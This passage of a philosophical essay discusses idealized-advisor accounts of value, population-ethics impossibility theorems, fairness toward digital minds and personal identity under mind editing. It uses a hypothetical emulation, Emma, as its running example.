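Different procedures may also produce different values. People's values often depend on accidents. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone meets Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, reads the Stoics because she does and ends up among libertarians. Perhaps even a person who eventually read every book would end up with values that depended on which ones they read first. Full information wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because ordinary facts may not tell people what to want for its own sake. Asking for reflective equilibrium isn't enough either, because someone has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Scientists may favor simple theories because the truth in their field has often turned out to be simple. A subjectivist can't give that reason in ethics, because on their view there is no moral truth until the procedure has finished.

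A fully informed version of a person might be unrecognizable to them. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a descendant of his own mind with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny flowing mirrors, which compute something no human has a concept for. He says it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, but that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. The ordinary Joe would prefer a world of puppies playing in the grass, which galaxy Joe calls a ridiculously severe mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Joe can't, or he may just have become alien. Carlsmith also asks whether the owner of a sick dog, Fido, should consult a galaxy-brained version of Fido about whether to put the dog down. Hardly anyone would want to, and it isn't obvious why a human's galaxy-brained descendant should have more authority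 than a dog's.

Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic reliably turns altruists into egoists. Should an altruist's idealized self read it? Beforehand she calls it brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. We can tell that an orator who convinces people that two plus two is five has misled them, because we can check the arithmetic, but there is nothing to check values against. One suggestion is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as a drug that makes people believe the next thing they hear. But people would love almost any town that happened to be their home town, and few of them regard that as brainwashing. The test also fails to catch the novel, which works through its content. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about the experience machine, if its users come to think that time inside it is the highest good.

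There are three problems with the obvious response, which is to let people choose their own procedure for improving themselves. Many people have no settled opinion about how to do this, or have several that conflict. Some might choose a procedure that kept them ignorant for good. Letting people choose would also treat their current opinions about procedures as infallible, though these are as likely to be confused as any of their other opinions. For example, Harriet's wish to be rid of her spite would automatically override the spite, though both are only desires.

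Telling people to use the procedure they would choose if they were idealized is circular, because working out what they would choose already requires a procedure for idealizing them. Requiring the idealized person to endorse the procedure doesn't help much, since a thoroughly brainwashed person would also endorse the brainwashing. Adding outside checks leads to a regress. Ten copies of Joe could think for a thousand years and take no step without the approval of ten more copies who had thought about that step for another thousand. But those copies would need checking too, and there is no clear reason to stop at ten copies rather than a hundred, or a thousand years rather than a billion. In practice people stop when they run out of time or money, but this procedure is supposed to *define* what is valuable, so an arbitrary stopping point makes the definition arbitrary too.

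### Whether anyone could be the advisor

Carlsmith's doubts build on older ones about *full-information accounts*, theories on which what is good for someone depends on what they would want if they knew everything relevant about their options. These theories are usually about a good life rather than all value, but they use the same method. In 1994 Sobel argued that nobody could know everything relevant, because some knowledge comes only from experience and some experiences exclude others. In his example, someone who has already kissed several people can't find out what kissing another person would have been like as a first kiss. Sobel still thinks accounts based on informed desires are the best available, so he treats this as a problem to solve.

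The advisor could forget each life before trying the next. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument, contrasts this "amnesia" version with a "serial" version in which the advisor remembers. The amnesiac can have any number of first kisses, but may judge the lives differently at different times, and then somebody has to combine the verdicts. Emulations could do this by restoring the same saved state before each kiss. A hundred kisses would produce a hundred honest reports from a hundred people, each of whom had experienced only one of them. Gwern replies that every method of judgment is subject to error, so it is unfair to demand a perfect advisor. That is a good defense of using advisors as a rough guide. It is weaker if the advisor's verdict is supposed to be what makes a life good, because the verdict then has no separate standard to approximate.

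Connie Rosati raised two more objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. First, people may not care what their ideal advisor wants. A tactless person's advisor needs empathy to understand how she hurts her friends. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care about the advisor's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie that an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like. Second, the advisor may be impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to have. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives would be so adaptable that they had no personality left with which to prefer either.

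Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't prove the advisor impossible, and that her arguments count only against advisors who know everything. They might not apply to an advisor who knew all that the person was *capable* of knowing. Rosati also objects that these accounts tie people to their current motives and so can't guide them in choosing what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's ideals for themselves are already among their motives.

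These replies are fairly convincing when applied to ordinary people. They are less convincing for an emulation, which could expand its memory or give itself new senses, so that what it could know would depend on choices it hadn't made yet. And if Emma is wondering whether to remove her own empathy, she may also be deciding whether to keep her ideals.

### What the doubts leave standing

Carlsmith thinks a person's values can still rule some things out. Different procedures may lead to much the same values, though whether reflective people would converge is an empirical question. Even if they don't, their values may have a lot in common. Very few of the people Joe might become would want to turn the universe into helium or spend their lives eating bricks, and practically none would torture cats. If all of them reject something, it is a mistake for Joe too, even if they disagree about much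 else. Some answers can be clear when others aren't, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes.

This amounts to a *partial ordering*, a ranking that puts some options above others and leaves the rest unranked. One commenter on Gwern's outline argued that if some of a person's well-informed selves recommend life A and others life B, we can say that the two lives are incomparable, and that a theory is no worse for admitting this. The simplest rule is to rank one option above another only if every idealized self prefers the first.

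Suppose Emma has a galaxy to allocate and two idealized selves to consult. They rank her options from best to worst:

| | Self 1 | Self 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Fill it with happy minds | Leave it wild |
| 2nd | Half minds, half wild | Half minds, half wild |
| 3rd | The same split, but wasting a tenth | The same split, but wasting a tenth |
| 4th | Leave it wild | Fill it with happy minds |
| Worst | Fill it with bricks | Fill it with bricks |

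The selves disagree about the best use of a galaxy, but they rule out two of the five options. Bricks come last on both lists, and the wasteful split is always worse than the efficient one. Emma can choose any of the other three.

She has to be careful if she chooses in stages. Suppose she has planned an efficient split and switches to filling the galaxy with minds. This is permissible because her selves disagree about which is better. Later she switches to the wasteful split, which is permissible for the same reason, but both selves consider it worse than her original plan. To avoid this, she has to remember the options she has given up and never choose one that both selves consider worse than an earlier option. An emulation that edited itself step by step could easily lose track of its earlier options.

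A partial ordering also depends on which selves Emma consults. Consulting another self can remove rankings but never add any, and a single self who liked bricks would bring the bricks back into consideration. Emma therefore still has to decide which selves count, but excluding a few clearly unreasonable ones is much easier than identifying her one true self.

Moral realists can avoid most of these problems. If moral facts don't depend on the judge, then galaxy Joe is either right or wrong about the mirrors, and the egoist novel is misleading if egoism is false. Idealizing then makes sense for the same reason as charging the watch. But realists still have to find out what the facts are, so realism mostly turns missing answers into unknown ones. It also doesn't guarantee that every question has an answer, because the moral facts could have gaps.

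Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing them. A person might believe that she should do whatever she would do with full information. If she then gets full information, what she should do depends on what she would do, which depends on what she thinks she should do, so she goes in circles until she simply decides. Carlsmith therefore treats idealized selves as advisors whom a person may overrule. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith's answer is that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

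Carlsmith admits to having no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from tossing a coin, but notes that people who choose in this way aren't indifferent between the options, as they would be between two identical tins of soup. That is plausible for someone deciding what kind of life to lead. It is less comforting when the chooser controls a galaxy, because the minds she creates will have to live with the values she chose for them.

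### An unknown answer and a missing one

When someone can't tell what to choose, their values may contain no answer, or they may contain one the person hasn't found. These can feel the same to the person choosing, but they call for different actions. Suppose a data center is failing, and Emma has time to rescue only one of two people, Ana and Ben, whose minds are paused on its servers.

In the version where the problem is ignorance, one of the two files is corrupt and will never run again, but nobody knows which. If Emma picks blindly, she has a 50 percent chance of saving someone. A one-hour test would raise that to 100 percent, so spending the hour would save half a life more on average. If there is no time for the test, a small extra benefit should decide the choice, because the odds are equal. For example, if Ana's drive also holds the only copy of a good novel, Emma should take Ana's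 drive.

In the other version both files work, and Emma knows all about both people. Ana is funny and devoted to her family, while Ben is difficult and writes wonderful music. This is a case of indeterminacy, because some of Emma's idealized selves would save Ana, others would save Ben, and nothing she cares about determines which of them to follow. Waiting an hour wouldn't help, because she has nothing to test. The novel doesn't settle the choice either, because the selves who would save Ben would still save him and give up the novel. So the two options aren't exactly equal, since even a small benefit would break an exact tie. Emma may save either person without making a mistake, though she will lose someone in both cases.

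Emma might not be able to tell whether her values contain an answer. If she searches for one that doesn't exist, she wastes an hour, but if she gives up on one that does, she may rescue a useless file and lose a person who could have lived. So she should look for an answer first, as long as the data center will hold out.

Some people extend this reasoning to values in general. They argue that people should defer to a long process of reflection, because they learn the answer if their idealized selves agree and lose nothing if they don't. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this is true only for people who have no firm convictions yet. Emma risks little by deferring if she has no opinion about galaxies. But if she is sure that she wants to go on caring about strangers, she might lose that conviction through reflection without correcting any mistake.

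## What proofs show about creating minds and dividing cosmic resources

Philosophers have proved that several moral judgments most people make without hesitation can't all be true. A typical proof starts from a few of these judgments and derives a contradiction, or something almost everyone rejects. The conflict remains no matter who makes the judgments, how they learned them, or how long and calmly they reflect. But the proof doesn't show which judgment is wrong, and it doesn't challenge someone who never accepted the starting judgments.

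### A thousand happy minds or a million dull ones

Suppose Emma has a computer that can run either 1,000 minds at a welfare of 100 or 1,000,000 minds at a welfare of 1. At zero, a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so life is wonderful at 100 and barely worth living at 1. Many people feel at once that the thousand would be better. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit found an argument for the million, the *mere addition* argument. Its general form is in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, and with Emma's numbers it goes like this:

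1. Call the thousand minds at 100 population A. Add 999,000 minds at 0.5, somewhere they have no effect on the others. The new lives are slightly good and nobody loses anything, so the enlarged population, A+, is not worse than A.
2. Compare A+ with Z, a million minds at 1. Z has the same number of minds, a higher total (1,000,000 against 599,500), a higher average (1 against about 0.6) and perfect equality. So Z is better than A+.
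3. So Z is better than A.

Parfit called the general result the *repugnant conclusion*: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living. A+ doesn't have to fit on Emma's computer, because the argument is about which populations are better, whether or not she can run them.

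Step 2 is harsh with these numbers, because the original thousand lose almost everything so that the others can gain half a point each. Parfit's version reaches Z through many smaller changes, each easier to accept. Anyone who rejects step 2 has to say that a population can be worse despite a higher total, a higher average and more equality.

Step 3 has a gap, because "not worse" doesn't mean "at least as good". If A and A+ can't be ranked against each other, Z could be better than A+ without being better than A. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) closes the gap by raising the original thousand people's welfare to 101 when the others arrive. A+ is then better for the thousand, and the newcomers would rather live at 0.5 than not at all. It is hard to deny that this change is an improvement, and if it is, Z is better than A.

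People who aren't utilitarians have this problem too. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* points out that the populations differ only in welfare, so the argument affects anyone who thinks welfare matters when everything else is equal.

### What it costs to avoid the conclusion

Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion, largely because the theories that avoid it have consequences that seem worse. One such theory ranks populations by average welfare. Suppose Emma is running the thousand minds at welfare 100 and must add either one miserable mind at −1 or a thousand more at 1. Adding the miserable mind would leave the average at about 99.9, and adding the slightly happy ones would lower it to 50.5, so on this theory she should create the miserable one.

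*Critical-level* theories count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold, and count lives below the threshold against the population. If the threshold is 10, a million minds with welfare 1 score −9 million, while a thousand minds in torment with welfare −100 score −110,000. On this theory, Emma should prefer the thousand minds in torment.

Jan Narveson holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Someone who wouldn't otherwise exist has no welfare to compare with, so creating that person can't be worse for them. Huemer objects that this would permit the creation of ten billion people in constant agony, provided that everyone already alive gained a little.

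Emma could also give up *transitivity*, the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. She could then rank A+ above A, Z above A+, and A above Z. But she would pay a little to move from A to A+, again to move from A+ to Z, and again to return to A, where she could start over. Philosophers call this a *money pump* and usually illustrate it with ordinary possessions. In Emma's case, each return from Z to A would mean deleting 999,000 people.

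### Arrhenius's theorem

Parfit (2016) reports that several people have reluctantly accepted the repugnant conclusion. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that this isn't enough to restore consistency. Someone might accept Z but still reject what Arrhenius calls the *very* repugnant conclusion, in which the larger population also includes people who suffer horribly. If only totals matter, a thousand minds at −100 together with 201,000 minds at 1 come to 101,000, which is better than the 100,000 of population A. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, sets out to prove that no ranking of populations can satisfy five conditions, none of which requires avoiding the ordinary repugnant conclusion:

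- Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Priority: making one person slightly better off doesn't justify bringing a large enough number of others down from excellent lives to lives barely worth living.
- Non-elitism: making one of the best-off people slightly worse off is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
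- Non-sadism: for some number of bad lives, adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding the bad ones.
- Quality: whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives that would be at least as good an addition as some number of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living.

The proof builds a circle of populations. In the table, level 1 is the lowest welfare at which life is worth living, and levels 2 and 3 are just above it.

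| | Population | Why it is at least as good as the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some excellent lives and some terrible ones | Priority, applied many times |
| 2 | Fewer excellent lives, and the rest at level 3 | Quality, with help from priority |
| 3 | An enormous number of lives, all at level 3 | Dominance, which makes it strictly better |
| 4 | The same number of lives, all at level 1 or 2 | Non-elitism, applied many times |
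| 5 | The excellent lives from population 1, and an enormous number at level 1 | Non-sadism, which leads back to population 1 |

Since population 3 is strictly better than population 4, population 1 comes out better than itself, which is impossible.

Specialists have checked this work closely. The philosopher Teruji Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives much shorter proofs and corrects an apparent problem in the theorem that Arrhenius favors. Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* discusses the doubtful assumption that a finite series of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare. Without this assumption, a theory could hold that no number of slight improvements would make a dull life as good as the best ones, and still satisfy all the conditions. Thornley's own theorem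 about risky choices doesn't need the assumption. The assumption is also harder to reject for emulations than for humans, because Emma's makers could presumably turn her happiness down a little at a time.

Others don't share the starting points. The philosopher Simon Knutsson says the theorems assume that happiness can make up for other people's suffering, which some people deny. Someone who denies this can reject the priority condition and avoid the contradiction, but may then have to reduce any number of excellent lives to lives barely worth living to relieve one sufferer slightly.

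### A chain of good bets

The next proof is about risk, which matters for cosmic resources because a project could be enormously valuable and still very unlikely to succeed. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates it with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is worth ten years but has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, and keeps offering exchanges on similar terms. After 50,000 exchanges, the prize is immense, but the chance of getting it is less than one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

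Suppose Emma can create a billion happy lives for certain, and someone offers her a 99 percent chance of creating ten billion instead, with nothing if the bet fails. Each further bet multiplies the prize by ten and keeps 99 percent of the previous chance. Every bet looks like an excellent trade, but her chance of creating any lives falls to about 90 percent after ten bets and 37 percent after a hundred. After a thousand, she has exchanged a billion certain lives for about a one in 23,000 chance of creating any.

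The problem remains even if the universe has no room for a prize that large. If the biggest possible prize were 10^30 times the first one, and each bet raised the prize by only 10 percent, Emma would need about 725 bets to reach it, and her chance of winning it would be roughly 0.07 percent.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles with small chances of large prizes is timid, reckless or non-transitive. A *timid* ranking sometimes lets a slight drop in the chance of a prize outweigh any finite increase in its size. A *reckless* ranking prefers any chance, however tiny, of some large enough prize to any certain good. A *non-transitive* ranking can put A above B and B above C without putting A above C. If a ranking isn't timid, a big enough prize always makes up for a slight drop in the chance. A series of such trades can lead from a certain good to a tiny chance of a huge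 prize, with each gamble ranked above the one before. If the ranking is also transitive, it must put the last gamble above the certain good, which makes it reckless.

The simplest way to be timid is to set an upper limit on how valuable anything can be. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life come very close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra happy years add almost no value, so the extra second of misery makes the second gamble worse. A limit also makes distant events relevant. If enough wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the universe may already be close to the limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would hardly matter.

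Some people would ignore chances below a threshold. But if the threshold is 0.00001, a chance of 0.000011 still counts, and a large enough prize at that chance is better than any certain good. Whether the threshold rules out Emma's thousandth bet depends on where someone happened to set it.

Recklessness also leads to paradoxes. In the *St. Petersburg gamble*, there is a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Whatever someone wins, they should want to exchange it for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless ranking allows a similar gamble, unless it violates the even more obvious principle that one option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well whatever happens.

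A reckless Emma would also prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but devote nearly all their resources to searching for infinite value instead. They grow more and more confident that the search is hopeless, but they keep going because they are never certain. Believing that recklessness is wrong may not keep Emma from having to act recklessly. One popular approach to moral uncertainty applies expected-utility theory to rival moral theories, and it implies that even a slight belief in a reckless theory should make her act recklessly. Beckstead and Thomas think this may count against the approach.

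Infinite populations make it hard to compare outcomes by total happiness, even without any risk. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy minds, the total stays infinite whether we create a billion more or delete a billion. If it also contains infinitely many minds that are as unhappy as the others are happy, the total for the same population depends on the order of counting. Counting two happy minds for every unhappy one makes the total grow without limit, while counting two unhappy minds for every happy one makes it fall without limit. Emma can still compare two futures that differ for only finitely many minds, but this doesn't help if her choice affects infinitely many.

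### Minds with outsized claims

Equal treatment also becomes harder when people can copy minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. For instance, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Designers could also remove the boredom and habituation that keep human pleasures short. If only total welfare mattered, humans should give these beings all their resources and, once no longer useful, die out.

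Few people accept that, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary principles lead to similar trouble. For example, if digital minds qualify for an equal basic income and multiply quickly, the payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. Distributing the money according to how much good it does would be no better for humans, because the money would buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

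Suppose Emma and 99 other people own a fund equally, and Emma makes 900 copies of herself. If each copy counts as a person with an equal share, Emma and her copies now own 90.1 percent of the fund, and everyone else's share has fallen from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Copying would dilute votes in the same way. People can't consistently believe that every person should have an equal vote, that copies are persons, that anyone may make as many copies as they can afford, and that nobody should be able to buy an election.

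Shulman and Bostrom would restrict copying or have Emma share her vote with her copies. They suggest asking whether such a rule would be fair to humans with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely regulate the practice. Sharing one vote seems fair on the day Emma makes the copies, when they all agree with her, but less fair twenty years later if the copies have different jobs, friends and politics and each still has only 1/901 of a vote.

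*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an online critique, argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two kinds of outsized claim on resources. One mind might gain more than anyone else from a given resource, or many ordinary minds might outweigh the rest by their numbers. The second possibility is much less exotic because majorities already outvote minorities, although it would be new that one person could manufacture the majority.

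It also isn't clear that identical copies add value. The easiest way to fill Emma's computer would be to scan one person and run the same life a million times. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether running one life N times is worth about N times as much as running it once, or about the same. If it is worth the same, a million identical lives at a welfare of 1 have a total value of 1, and Emma should choose the thousand lives as long as they differ from each other.

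### Whether to trust feelings about large numbers

One response to the proofs is to give up the feeling that the thousand minds are better. In 2004 the philosopher John Broome argued that nobody should trust anybody's intuitions about very large numbers, not even a great philosopher's. Intuition was enough to judge a log bridge, but people needed engineering to span wide rivers with steel and concrete. Huemer shows how badly people judge repeated small effects with the example of folding a sheet of paper, a thousandth of an inch thick, in half fifty times. Most people guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles. Perhaps people also underestimate the total value of a million slightly good lives.

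Huemer suspects other biases too. People comparing A with Z may ask which they would rather live in and so ignore how many others get to live. They may also picture a life at −1 when they mean to picture one at 2. That could matter a great deal to Emma, because an error of a few points in measuring welfare would make little difference for the thousand but could mean that a million lives measured as slightly good are actually slightly bad.

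Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, finds Broome's and Huemer's arguments for this diagnosis unconvincing. *Intuitions about large number cases* considers whether enough hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, could be worse than two years of torture for one person. Many people think not, and the paper argues that this view has decent intuitive support that doesn't depend on imagining huge numbers. The numbers in Emma's case are also fairly small. A million is the population of a large city, and people who govern cities have some practice in thinking about numbers that size.

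Someone who distrusts these feelings and relies on totals instead must also accept the very repugnant conclusion, and will probably accept Emma's bets. Beckstead and Thomas concede that people's horror at recklessness may come from an inability to grasp enormous prizes. But the objections about St. Petersburg gambles and the endless search for infinite value remain, because they rest on general principles rather than on a feeling about size.

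### Incomplete rankings and a relaxed requirement

Another response is to accept a partial ordering. If A and A+ can't be ranked, Parfit's third step fails and Emma may choose either the thousand or the million. Huemer's version is harder to block, because Emma would have to deny that making every existing person better off and adding only good lives is an improvement. Arrhenius doesn't assume a complete ranking either, so an incomplete one still has to violate at least one of the five conditions. However, calling two populations unrankable is less shocking than calling the apparently better one worse.

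Giving up transitivity doesn't solve the problem. Arrhenius reports that versions of the theorem about what people *ought* to choose don't assume transitivity. In those versions, conditions as plausible as the original five can forbid every available option.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), 29 philosophers and economists agree that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it leads to Parfit's conclusion, and that the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense. They don't endorse the conclusion, and they disagree about why a theory needn't avoid it. Some distrust the intuition against it, some treat the proofs as good arguments for it, and others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning. They also quote Parfit's late admission that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their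 conclusions seemed implausible.

The agreement is useful because the field had focused mainly on avoiding the repugnant conclusion. It doesn't answer Arrhenius's theorem, which replaces the requirement to avoid that conclusion with a weaker one about terrible lives. In *The Problem of Optimal Population Size*, Arrhenius and Campbell see only three ways to respond to such theorems: abandon a condition, become a moral skeptic, or explain why the theorems don't matter.

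### Whether inconsistent principles lead to bad choices

Rival moral theories may agree about the options that someone actually has, so Emma doesn't need a complete theory to make one good choice. Similarly, if three clocks show 11:40, 11:45 and 11:50, at least two are wrong, but their owner can still be fairly confident that the noon train hasn't left.

The main defense of present-day policymaking is that it may not depend much on which theory of population ethics is right. Broome worried that disagreement about population might prevent people from working out what to do about the climate, although "climate change will not wait while we sort ourselves out". *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* quotes this worry and considers whether the choice of theory makes much difference in practice. Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion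 Have Important Implications for Axiology* that the proofs are less of an obstacle to policy than many people think.

The defense works less well for Emma. Ranking by total welfare favors the million minds, while ranking by average welfare or with a critical level of 10 favors the thousand. But whether the theories clash depends partly on the hardware. *Resolving the repugnant conclusion* points out that when the possible populations are limited, the conclusion no longer follows by logic alone. If Emma's computer could run only 50,000 minds at a welfare level of 1, the thousand would also have the higher total.

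Sometimes a compromise comes close to satisfying everybody. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. Someone who cares only about total welfare loses about 0.01 percent under the third policy. The humans may still get more than 90 percent of what they would want, because even a tiny share of such enormous wealth would make them extremely rich. The main difficulty is ensuring that the majority keeps its promise, but a person with inconsistent principles could do very well by choosing this policy.

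Inconsistency is more dangerous when Emma makes a series of choices, or when someone else decides which choices to offer her. Suppose she accepts all five of Arrhenius's conditions and is running population 5, in which nobody suffers. An adviser could propose a move to population 4, then to 3, 2 and finally 1. Her principles allow every step, and she ends up creating terrible lives. If she remembers her earlier options, as she must with a partial ordering, she will see from the non-sadism condition that population 5 was at least as good as population 1. She will then know that something has gone wrong before she creates anyone who suffers, even if she can't say which of her principles is wrong.

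## Thought experiments about changing one's own mind

Emma can catch the adviser only because she judges population 1 by the principles she started with. If the adviser had also adjusted her principles a little at each step, she might have arrived at population 1 and seen nothing wrong with it. The special difficulty with rewriting one's own motives is that the choice changes the person who will judge it. Suppose Emma cares about strangers and is considering an edit that would remove that concern. She thinks the edited Emma would be callous, while the edited Emma would think her earlier self was sentimental and wasted a lot of money. Each would prefer her own motives without having misunderstood anything.

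### One operation described twice

It isn't clear when a person survives a drastic edit to their mind. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a machine that swaps the information in the brains of two people, A and B, so that A's body ends up with B's memories and character, and B's body with A's. Before the swap, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, selfishly, which body should get which treatment.

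Suppose A wants the money to go to B's body, B wants it to go to A's body, and the experimenter pays A's body and tortures B's. The person in B's body remembers asking for the opposite and complains. The person in A's body is delighted and remembers choosing wisely. Williams gets similar results in other cases. In one, A is prone to anxiety, B has frightful memories, and each hopes to leave the trouble behind in his old body. Afterwards each reports that he still has it. So it looks as though A and B have swapped bodies, and that people follow their memories and character.

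Williams then tells a second story. A man who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that he will first make you forget this announcement, which is no comfort. He will also wipe out the rest of your memories and give you false ones. Finally, he says that he will copy the false ones from another living person's brain, so they will fit that person's life. None of this makes the torture less frightening. People can go mad and still feel pain, and now you have the madness to dread as well. But the same thing happens to A in the first story.

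The second story differs from the first in that the man keeps saying "you" and hardly mentions the other person. Someone might object that he has left out the crucial fact, which is that you will wake up in the other body. Williams answers with a series of cases, each of which ends with the torture of the person in A's body:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. His character changes too.
3. He also acquires made-up memories.
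4. The new memories and character match those of a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, but B stays as he was.
6. B also receives A's memories and character.

A obviously has reason to fear the pain in case 1, and it is hard to see which later step would remove that reason. Case 6 differs from case 5 only in what happens to B, so if the person in A's body isn't A in case 6, the exactly similar person in case 5 isn't A either. Anyone who accepts that A no longer exists in case 5 has to explain at which step he ceased to exist.

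Williams didn't know which option would be wise and found this "rather disturbing". He tentatively suggested that A should assume that a person goes with their body, and so choose to have the pain inflicted on B's body, but he called this risky.

This is strong evidence that a careful person's judgment can be unstable. When two groups answer differently worded questions differently, some people may have read carelessly or missed a fact. Williams knew that both descriptions were of the same operation and argued for each conviction at length, yet he still held both. If the question has an answer, one of the convictions was wrong, and he couldn't tell which. But this is one man's report about a story he wrote himself, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

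Later philosophers have argued about where the conflict comes from. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, highlights Williams's observation that imagining the case from the inside favors the body, while imagining it from the outside favors the mind. Emma might therefore get the answer she wanted about an edit by choosing how to imagine it.

### Parfit's reply

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects both stories' assumption that the person in pain must either be A or not be A. He starts with a version of Williams's second story, in which a surgeon has a row of switches that each replace a few of Parfit's memories and character traits with Napoleon's. It is hard to believe that flipping one more switch could end his existence, so he seems to survive even when the surgeon has flipped them all. But a similar argument suggests that he would survive if surgeons gradually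 replaced all his cells with exact duplicates. Parfit then combines the two kinds of replacement. Surgeons replace more and more of his cells with different ones, until they have destroyed his brain and body and built a replica of the film star Greta Garbo.

Parfit clearly survives at the near end of this range and clearly doesn't at the far end. In the middle cases, he thinks it more plausible that the question "Will that be me?" has no answer than that there is a sharp line where a few cells determine whether he survives. Nobody could ever find such a line. He calls the question empty because someone who knew which cells, memories and traits would remain would already know everything that was going to happen.

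Williams had anticipated this reply and thought it useless to the person on the operating table. Someone can fear pain, or hope that it will happen to somebody else, but can't expect a pain that is neither theirs nor not theirs. Lawyers may be able to decide by convention who owns some strangely altered property, but A can't use a convention to decide whether to be afraid. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023) makes the point by arguing that if it could be indeterminate whether I am Q, it could be indeterminate whether I see the white room that Q sees, which seems impossible.

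Parfit admits that his view is hard to believe. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he explains this by saying that many people have inconsistent beliefs.

They don't believe in souls, but they still feel that a future person must either be them or not be them, and only something like a soul could guarantee that.

Parfit also argues that identity matters less than people think. Suppose he is partly paralyzed and his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft Parfit's head onto his brother's healthy body. Some people would refuse because they think Parfit would die and his brother would wake up with the delusion of being him. Parfit would accept. The resulting person would have his brain, his memories and a working body, and if that person's identity depends only on whose torso it is, Parfit doesn't see how it can matter much. He thinks what mostly matters is psychological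 continuity and connectedness, the links of memory, intention and character over time, which are partly a matter of degree.

Accepting Parfit's view would free Emma from worrying about whether a restored or copied file is really her, but it would make editing her motives more awkward. If part of what matters in survival is that her character persists, then deleting her concern for strangers destroys some of what matters, though Parfit's view doesn't specify how much. This is true even if the edited Emma is perfectly content.

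### Choosing to become a vampire

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. These vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals and gain immortality, speed and strength. All your friends and relatives have already converted and tell you it is the best thing ever.

*Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes Paul's definitions of the two kinds of experience that make this choice hard. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what she couldn't have learned without having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes her point of view enough to revise her core preferences. According to a review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, she thinks the combination makes the problem "doubly serious". You don't know what being a vampire is like, and even if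 you did, you might value it differently once you were one. In a 2014 piece for Oxford University Press, Paul notes that people try to make such decisions by imagining how they would react, but here the reaction would be someone else's. Friends who are already vampires are no help, because they judge as vampires.

In a passage Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what life with the child would be like and putting a value on it. She doesn't conclude that choices like this are always irrational, and suggests that people could ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become. That curiosity may be a good enough reason for one person to become a vampire, but it is a bad reason for someone like Emma, who controls a galaxy, because everybody else would have to live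 with the results.

But Emma may not need to know what an edit feels like. A man considering a drug that removes pity can predict that he will treat people worse, even if he cannot imagine how it feels to have no pity. Paul's argument is strongest when the value of a change lies in the experience, and much weaker when it lies in what the changed person will do to others.

### Averaging the selves

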